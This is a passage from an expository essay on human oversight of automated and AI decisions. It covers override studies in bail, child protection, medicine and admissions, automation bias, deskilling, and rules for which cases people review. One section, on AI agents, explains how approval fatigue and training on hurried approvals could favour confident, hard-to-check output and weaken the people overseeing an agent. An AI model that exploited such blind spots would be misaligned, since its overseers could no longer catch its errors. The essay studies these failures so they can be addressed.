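A veto can also improve accuracy yet do more harm than good, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose the system refuses some renewals and the doctor overrules it, rightly for 60 patients and wrongly for 10. The doctor's vetoes produce 50 more correct decisions. But if a dangerous renewal is ten times as harmful as a delay, the doctor has prevented 60 units of harm and caused 100. A clinic might therefore let any doctor block a renewal, but ask for a second opinion before a doctor releases one that the system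 has blocked.

The ECG counts don't distinguish missed heart conditions from false alarms. If each of the 71 rightful vetoes caught a condition that the machine had missed, and each of the 102 wrongful ones led only to an unnecessary test, the vetoes did more good than harm as long as a miss was at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. If the rightful vetoes only prevented unnecessary tests and the wrongful ones caused misses, the vetoes did more damage than the fall in accuracy suggests. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors' vetoes help has to count the two kinds of mistake separately. It also has to decide how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm (*k*) before it sees the counts, because anyone can defend a bad veto afterwards by choosing a large enough *k*.

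### Broken legs

The best argument for a veto is that a person may know something the machine doesn't. In Meehl's "broken leg" example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Even if the formula is excellent, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. The prescription system's equivalent might be a patient who mentions at the pharmacy counter that she is pregnant, which her record doesn't yet show.

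People see too many cases as exceptions. Few of the facts that make a case look special are decisive, and most of them also turn up in cases that the machine gets right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, divides the information that a judge can see and an algorithm can't into two kinds. Some of it, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, may help to predict what a defendant will do. The rest, such as a defendant's manner in court, is noise, but the judge sees both kinds together and isn't told which is which.

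People may not learn from experience to tell good vetoes from bad ones, because they often get no evidence that a veto was wrong. A judge who jails a harmless defendant on a hunch never finds out that the person would have stayed out of trouble. A doctor who stops a dangerous prescription will remember it, but may never learn that other prescriptions they stopped were sound.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

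*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured what judges' overrides achieve in a large mid-Atlantic US city. From 2016 until early 2020, bail judges there saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and they often departed from the recommendation. By law they could consider only whether the defendant was likely to miss a court date or be arrested again. The score predicted the same two things, so the judges and the algorithm had the same task.

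Judges may overrule a score simply because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they compared how many of those released went on to misbehave with how many would have if the algorithm had chosen which 70 percent to release.

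Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if free. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Among defendants below a given risk score, they measured how the misconduct rate changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

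The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better to choose at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes.

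The better judges overruled the score about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to race and similar characteristics, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

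If the court gives every judge the same veto, it gets the bad overrides of most judges along with the good overrides of a few. Giving the veto only to judges who use it well would be better, but the court could not easily identify them in advance. Their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people. That is enough to show that a person can add something to the score, but not to say with much confidence what sort of person does.

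These results seem to conflict with those of the Dane County trial because the two studies measured different things. In Dane County, using the risk score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. When the two disagreed, the score usually recommended harsher terms, and the trial counted the extra unnecessary bail against it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. An algorithm may rank people better than a judge does and still recommend jail for too many of them. A court with such an algorithm could decide how many people to release and use the algorithm to choose which ones.

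### Child protection workers who know more than the score

The best field evidence for the veto comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review reports of abuse and neglect. The teams have only minutes for each family and can send an investigator to only about 30 percent of families. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, and was free to ignore it.

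The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before and no more of the children with high scores. The teams made different and better choices among children with similar scores. When investigators visited, they found existing injuries about 11 percent of the time with the score, compared with 6 percent without it.

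Here the workers' vetoes can be checked roughly by looking at children with the highest score, 20, whom the team decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, some of these children later came to serious harm. Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, and the average for this group was almost 0.6 standard deviations above normal. When teams knew the score and still decided against a visit, the average was only about 0.1 above normal. The groups were small and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that the workers usually had good reason to overrule the score.

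The workers had an advantage that the bail judges lacked. The agency had deliberately built the score from past records only, so only the workers knew what the caller had just reported, and they knew the score left it out. Because the score already summarised the family's history, they seem to have spent more of the discussion on the present. Their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Working in a group may also have helped, though the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

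The trial is much weaker evidence for the workers' contribution than for the score's, because the law ruled out letting the score decide alone and Grimon and Mills had to simulate that case. They assumed that investigators would have visited the 30 percent of children with the highest risk. They also assumed that skipping a visit would have done no harm to children whom only the workers chose to investigate, which favours the score. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the score alone for any realistic benefit from a visit, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The abstract's statement that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" is therefore too strong as far as harm to children is concerned. The simulation gives firmer evidence that using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income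 families than workers investigated without it, with no sign that their children would have been safer.

### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

An experienced professional might also make a decision depend less on which model was used, since two equally accurate models can give the same person quite different scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two models to predict admission, one from a single year of past decisions and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate but put 73 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

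Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be random. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. However, only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 1.1 points. An effect that large would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter, so applicants who missed out on it because of an arbitrary modelling choice would have reason to complain.

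The officers may also have resisted the arbitrary part of the scores by paying little attention to the scores. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if no officer had looked at the scores, because the models were built to predict the officers' decisions. Officers who ignored the scores would have avoided their errors but also missed their useful information. The experiment can't show whether the officers made better decisions, because admissions has no agreed right answer to compare them with.

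The same difficulty arises wherever people pursue aims that the score leaves out. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. Those overrides may have been poor predictions but still done what the judges intended. Such aims are not always good, however. In Kentucky, judges replaced the recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

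### The average over hundreds of experiments

The bail judges appear to be more typical than the child protection workers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it.

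The combination did worse than the better of the two parties working alone (*g* = −0.35). The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 results mostly involving older kinds of AI. The figures then were 0.64 and −0.23. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern has held through a large change in technology.

The second estimate matters more for the veto but rests on less evidence. It comes from 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20, though chance still could not easily explain it. The method also exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because its benchmark is whichever of the person or machine scored higher in each experiment, and when the two are about equally good, the higher scorer's lead is partly luck.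 A weakness of the first estimate is that smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Both averages also combine creative work with decisions, and measures of speed and quality with measures of accuracy. Few of these experiments isolate a veto, so −0.35 is not an estimate of how much a doctor's override worsens performance. Results varied so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any one application. Combinations of person and machine came closer to the better of the two, or beat it, more often when each handled different parts of the task. The child protection workers used their score in a similar arrangement, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding about divided tasks as an idea to test in future experiments, not as proof that dividing a task improves results. AI agents searched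 for papers, read them and extracted the data for the analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

Most experiments also don't measure how people's use of a veto changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. They propose measuring the effect of the first piece of advice separately from the effect of habit, and testing how people perform when they lose the tool after long use. A doctor may examine the prescription system's first hundred renewals carefully but approve the ten-thousandth with little scrutiny, and a trial that ended after the first hundred would not detect the change.

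## Why human overseers miss machine errors

A veto helps only if the person who holds it notices a mistake, and noticing alone is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce a system's risks. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know that something is wrong and what would fix it, be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control, in the paper's terms), and intend to do the job properly.

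Oversight fails if any one of these four conditions is missing. If each condition held for 90% of mistakes, independently of the others, the overseer would stop only about 66% of mistakes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, if a clinic tells a doctor to supervise the prescription system but allows no time to read the records, the doctor is not morally responsible for the system's mistakes, even if the job description assigns that responsibility.

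### How each condition fails

Overseers can have the authority to override a machine but be unable to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Time pressure can also prevent an override, when a person has only a split second to press the button and needs longer.

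Expertise doesn't help overseers catch a fault that no single case reveals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a sepsis prediction program that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors had used it routinely without recognising how poor it was. They saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out how often it missed sepsis.

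An overseer may also have the power and information to intervene but be unable to use them. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. Sterz and colleagues point out that supervising automated vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. If so, the driver isn't solely to blame, because even a more conscientious one would eventually lose focus.

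Overseers' intentions depend heavily on what their employer rewards. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many approved notices without a proper review. The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

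Penalties for disagreeing with a machine can also lead overseers to accept its errors. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful answer stand because they can't think of a good enough justification for rejecting it. Sánchez adds that a doctor may be liable for rejecting a correct recommendation, though also for following a wrong one. Accountability can make overseers more careful, so the harm comes from making them justify only their disagreements. A clinic could reduce that harm by asking doctors to explain a random sample of their approvals as well.

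Even a well-motivated overseer will struggle to catch errors when they are rare. If the prescription system gets five renewals in a thousand wrong, a doctor who checks 50 a day will encounter a mistake about once every four days. After weeks of checks that almost never matter, the doctor may reasonably pay more attention to something else. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". Frequent false alarms, by contrast, make people trust the machine too little. In a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, 27 percent tended to trust AI alerts too much and 32 percent resisted them. Alert fatigue was the factor most closely associated with an intention to override. The nurses were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that fatigue caused the resistance.

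Organisations often take all four conditions for granted. The EDPS lists twelve false assumptions about oversight. Two concern the machine: that it will operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Seven concern people and machines together: that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that operators have the authority to overrule the system, that they have the means to do so, that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The last three are that operators know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions. The EDPS gives a real example of failure for nearly every assumption. These examples show that the assumptions can be false, but not how often they are.

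### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias is hard to measure outside a laboratory. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. If the system was right that often, the officers may have followed it only when it was right. To separate bias from justified trust, researchers need cases in which they know the machine is wrong.

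Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but still fell from 82 to 46 percent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software, and no patient was at risk, so we can't infer from these figures how many cancers radiologists would miss in a clinic.

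A machine can also mislead people by not flagging something. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers working alone found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed. When they had the AI's prompts, they found a median of 39 percent. An overseer who reviews only a system's warnings would not catch this kind of error.

Bad advice from people may be just as harmful. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the physicians thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Replacing the machine with a senior colleague would not remove the problem, though the colleague would advise far fewer doctors.

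### Heart sounds and a failing machine

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether overseers notice when a reliable machine begins to fail. In the experiment, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They were first told that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But the researchers had set its answers to be right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

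The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. This is a common remedy for automation bias, because a person who has already formed a view should find it easier to question the machine's. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. If the method made no difference, a gap that large would still appear a little under one time in ten, so it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judging first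 did not help the physicians, but only weak evidence that it made them less accurate.

The physicians' first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so the physicians were still hearing the sounds about as well as before. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80 percent of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. That physician's first answer would differ from the AI's in about 26 percent of cases when the AI is 90 percent accurate, and in 80 percent when it is always wrong.

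But the physicians seem to have taken the disagreements as evidence that they themselves were wrong. Their confidence in their first answers dropped earlier than their trust in the AI, even though only the AI had become less accurate. Bainbridge had asked whose answer should stand when an operator and a controller disagree. In the last block, the AI's answer was always wrong, but these physicians ended up with it almost half the time.

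How well the physicians' oversight worked depends on the comparison. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI would have been alone. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians working without it. Even in the last block, when every override was correct, patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched the AI off.

The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience did not affect the results. None of the participants could examine a patient or see other clinical information. The system's accuracy also fell from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases, which few systems do. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but a doctor in practice might learn from a colleague or a later test that the system had been wrong.

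### Testing people and machine together

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment in which researchers at the university compared the effects of good and bad advice on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, and with both the prediction and the notes.

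Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods report the results of their study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. A fall of 100 percent means that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about safe patients than about those in an emergency.

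The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses working alone found easy. Its misleading predictions on easy cases led the nurses to get them wrong too, although in principle each side could have covered the other's weaknesses. The nurses had the vital signs and were free to ignore the prediction, but they lacked a way to know when it was wrong.

Dekker and Woods had argued against Fitts's list that automation changes the rest of the work. The group's method, Joint Activity Testing, applies this point to evaluation. Testers choose increasingly difficult cases, including some where the algorithm does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. They measure how people perform with and without the algorithm at each level of difficulty, and report the levels separately instead of averaging them.

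An average can hide failures. If a prediction improves nurses' performance by 60 percent in 95 cases out of a hundred and makes it 110 percent worse in the other five, the average is still a gain of about 50 percent. Averaging may explain why so many studies of medical AI are favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, found that 76 of the 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported positive results. A hospital should take the average gain seriously, since most of its patients would benefit. But it also needs to know what happens to the other five patients in a hundred, especially if a single fault could affect thousands of patients in the same way.

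Joint Activity Testing shows how badly people do when the machine fails. It doesn't replace a field trial such as MASAI, because the testers choose how often the machine fails, so the results can't show how much harm to expect in a year. It is also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. Most participants in this study were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether professionals are better at resisting bad predictions.

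### Skill that fades with disuse

Overseers who can catch errors today may lose that ability if the machine does the work for long enough. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software. That rate fell to 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

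That drop is alarming if the software caused it, because missed adenomas can kill. But the study was not randomised, so changes in the mix of patients, the season or the clinics' routines could also explain the drop. Two periods of three months also can't show whether a loss of skill lasts.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had the software and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while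 they had the software. Their rate was 36.3 percent after it was removed, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was no better or worse than their starting rate.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were using the software in other procedures at the time, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That is reassuring for a hospital whose software breaks down for months, but less so for oversight, because an overseer needs the skill while the machine is in use.

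The Norwegian result is also imprecise, even though the trial covered 5,013 procedures. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial did not count polyps under five millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in finding those. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, and by then they had also had many months of ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Skill loss is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

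### Overseeing AI agents

The colonoscopy software marks one spot at a time, and the doctor can look at that spot again. AI agents carry out a series of steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, so an overseer has much more to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents weaken the people who are supposed to supervise them.

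Human overseers miss errors partly because an agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than they can read them. The agent also regularly stops to ask for permission, and people who approve dozens of these requests stop reviewing them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. They take shortcuts too. For instance, experienced programmers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. Users also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it properly.

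Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will reward confident, skimmable output, which is even harder to scrutinise. This would happen without any developer intending it if approval became a poor measure of whether the user had checked the work.

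What we know about rare errors and automation bias supports the first part of the argument well, but the later parts are more speculative. Some of the evidence for mental decline comes from users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which didn't test whether anyone could catch an agent's errors. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop "potential". The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" also combines two roles. A programmer who hands work to an agent loses practice at programming, but an outside evaluator who checks samples of the agent's work may get more practice at finding faults. The argument therefore applies mainly to users who are expected to supervise their own tools.

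Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also reject the view that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that this depends on future advances and that no agent will be perfect. But under the first half of the two-part rule, approvals become useless once the agent makes fewer mistakes alone than with a tired person approving each step, even if it still makes some.

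### What tests show about the remedies

The heart-sound experiment counts against relying on an independent first judgment. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier, more encouraging work in which making people think about a case first partly reduced the influence of the machine's answer, though people liked the system less. The doctors in the ECG study also answered first, but they held on to too many wrong answers, the opposite problem from the heart-sound physicians. A doctor who answers first still has to decide whether to believe that answer or the machine's. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians who considered the machine's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in arrangements where one side handed its work to the other. The meta-analysis doesn't directly test judging first, but it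 gives little support to a strict sequence.

First judgments may be more useful to an institution than to the person who makes them. If the hospital in the heart-sound experiment had kept a running count of how often physicians' first answers differed from the AI's, it could have seen disagreements increase without relying on any one physician to notice. Sánchez proposes tracking disagreements and overrides as a sign of trouble, but says the idea still needs testing.

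Telling people the right answer after each case, known as outcome feedback, looks more promising. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten of the studies gave participants feedback. In those, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = 0.12), while in the rest they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17). The difference between the two groups of studies could be due to chance.

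None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also scarcest in the tasks that are hardest to oversee, such as bail hearings and cancer screening. General training doesn't seem to substitute adequately for it. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received faulty advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the physicians given faulty advice would have done even worse without it.

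Explanations have a poor record when people get no feedback. Berger and colleagues found that human-machine combinations with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Combinations with both tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though that figure rests on only 24 results. In the Ohio State experiment, the highlighted vital signs did little to help nurses resist a misleading prediction. In a study described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS lists the benefits of explanation among assumptions it considers false, but it also recommends that systems explain their decisions and cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple.

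These results may differ because some explanations take more work to check than others. A box around a suspected polyp shows a doctor where to look, and the doctor can check that spot in a second. A fluent argument for a diagnosis can take as long to check as making the diagnosis from scratch, so a busy doctor may accept it unchecked. Sánchez suggests something similar but treats it as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it.

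Planted test cases are meant to help overseers catch rare errors. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work of AI agents in the same way, and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. In the prescription clinic, planting 200 errors among 10,000 renewals would raise the frequency of faulty ones from one in 200 to about one in 40. If the doctor caught 150 of the planted errors, the clinic could estimate that the doctor was also missing about a quarter of the real ones.

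The EDPS recommends planting errors in X-ray screening without giving test results, and Mitchell and colleagues propose the method for agents. It has at least two weaknesses. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a doctor might get very good at spotting wrong doses and still miss a new kind of error. A doctor who expects more errors may also block more sound renewals. In the clinic, blocking an extra half a percent of them would affect about 50 patients, as many as the system's real mistakes. The heart-sound experiment suggests that feedback matters more than the number of errors, because most physicians didn't notice even when the AI was wrong ten times in a row.

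The evidence for rotation and manual practice is even weaker. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between assisted and unassisted work and having them regularly do the task without AI. Bainbridge similarly recommended a period of manual control in each shift. The Norwegian trial is mildly encouraging, since the experienced doctors did about as well after months with the software as they had before. But the Polish doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without the software when their detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, their regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

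Manual practice on real patients can also put them at risk. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the software, so they would probably miss some if a clinic switched it off to keep them in practice. Practice on simulators or old recordings would avoid that risk, and a trainer who already knew the answers could give the doctors immediate feedback.

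## Choosing which cases a person still checks

A doctor who checks every prescription renewal spends most of the day on renewals that need no correction, and may miss the few that do. A clinic can instead have the doctor check only the cases where a check is most likely to matter. It can also have the doctor check every case while the system is new, and fewer as its record grows. Utah's prescription pilots combine the two approaches.

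### When a review is worth its cost

A machine should decide a case alone when

expected loss if the machine decides < expected loss after human review + cost of the review.

An expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. If a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it, the rule becomes

*p* < *q* + *c*/*L*,

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *q* is the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has reviewed it, *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the harm of a mistake. If a review costs $10 and a mistake does $2,000 of harm, *c*/*L* is 0.005, so a review pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than half a percentage point. If a mistake did only $200 of harm, the review would have to lower the chance by more than five points.

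Suppose that 9,000 of every 10,000 renewals are routine and the other 1,000 are complicated, and that the system does better on the routine ones and doctors do better on the complicated ones.

| Who decides | Mistakes in 9,000 routine renewals | Mistakes in 1,000 complicated renewals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Doctors alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| System for routine, doctors for complicated | 18 | 20 | 38 |

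Dividing the cases between doctors and the system prevents 12 of the system's mistakes, which would cause $24,000 of harm, and the reviews cost $10,000. If doctors also decided the routine renewals, the clinic would spend another $90,000 and make 62 more mistakes.

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow derived an early version of this rule for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject option, the machine declines to answer when its best answer is too likely to be wrong. If a rejection is one-twentieth as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 95 percent sure. Chow treated every rejection as equally bad, so the rule ignores whether the person who receives the case will do better. The Swedish screening trial likewise used the software's risk score to choose between one radiologist and two.

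Learning to defer, a method computer scientists have developed since about 2018, takes into account how well the person would do on each case. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's answer. They penalise the system for its own mistake if it keeps a case, and for the expert's mistake if it passes the case on. The system may therefore learn to keep a case it is only 60 percent sure about if experts get such cases right only half the time. The method needs many past decisions by the experts who will receive the cases, and it usually assumes that they will perform as they did before once the machine takes the other cases.

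### Measuring what people do with a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a way to choose the cases without modelling how people think. Their method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The machine gives each statement a probability *x* of being true, and the probabilities must be calibrated, so that 80 percent of the statements rated at 80 percent really are true. If the machine decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer then measures *V*(*x*), the share of answers people get right when they see the probability *x*. The machine should decide whenever

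*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Say the machine rates a statement at 95 percent. If people who see that figure are right only 88 percent of the time, because some of them prefer their own hunch, the machine should decide. At 55 percent the machine is barely better than a coin toss, and people who look the statement up may do much better. *V* is called a sufficient statistic because the designer can find the best division of cases without knowing anything else about people's behaviour, such as whether they err through laziness, bias or ignorance.

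A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the machine on average, since that person could always follow it. The case for automation here depends on people giving the machine too little weight. In the experiment, online participants who checked facts with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it too little weight almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own evidence. The heart-sound physicians made the opposite mistake of losing confidence in themselves, so a clinic can't assume which way its doctors will err.

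Agarwal and colleagues estimated *V* from one round of the experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, and tested all five in a second round. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The most accurate policy let the machine decide when it was confident and gave people the other statements along with the machine's probability. Hiding that probability made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well between people and the machine rather than from having both work on the same case.

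They also estimated the best division of statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. People would still get a substantial, though much smaller, share, but the combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. It would then be hard to justify paying a reviewer on the basis of accuracy.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases the machine has kept. This assumption can fail when the person and the machine rely on the same evidence. In the experiment, their judgments were only weakly correlated. But a doctor who reads the system's summary has much less independent evidence than a participant with a search engine.

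### How deferral fails

All these methods depend on the machine's estimate of its own reliability. If the prescription system misclassified half of the complicated renewals as routine, it would decide 500 cases that a doctor should have seen, and total mistakes would rise from 38 to 44. Developers can correct a miscalibrated system by comparing its past estimates with what happened, but the correction works only if new cases resemble the old ones.

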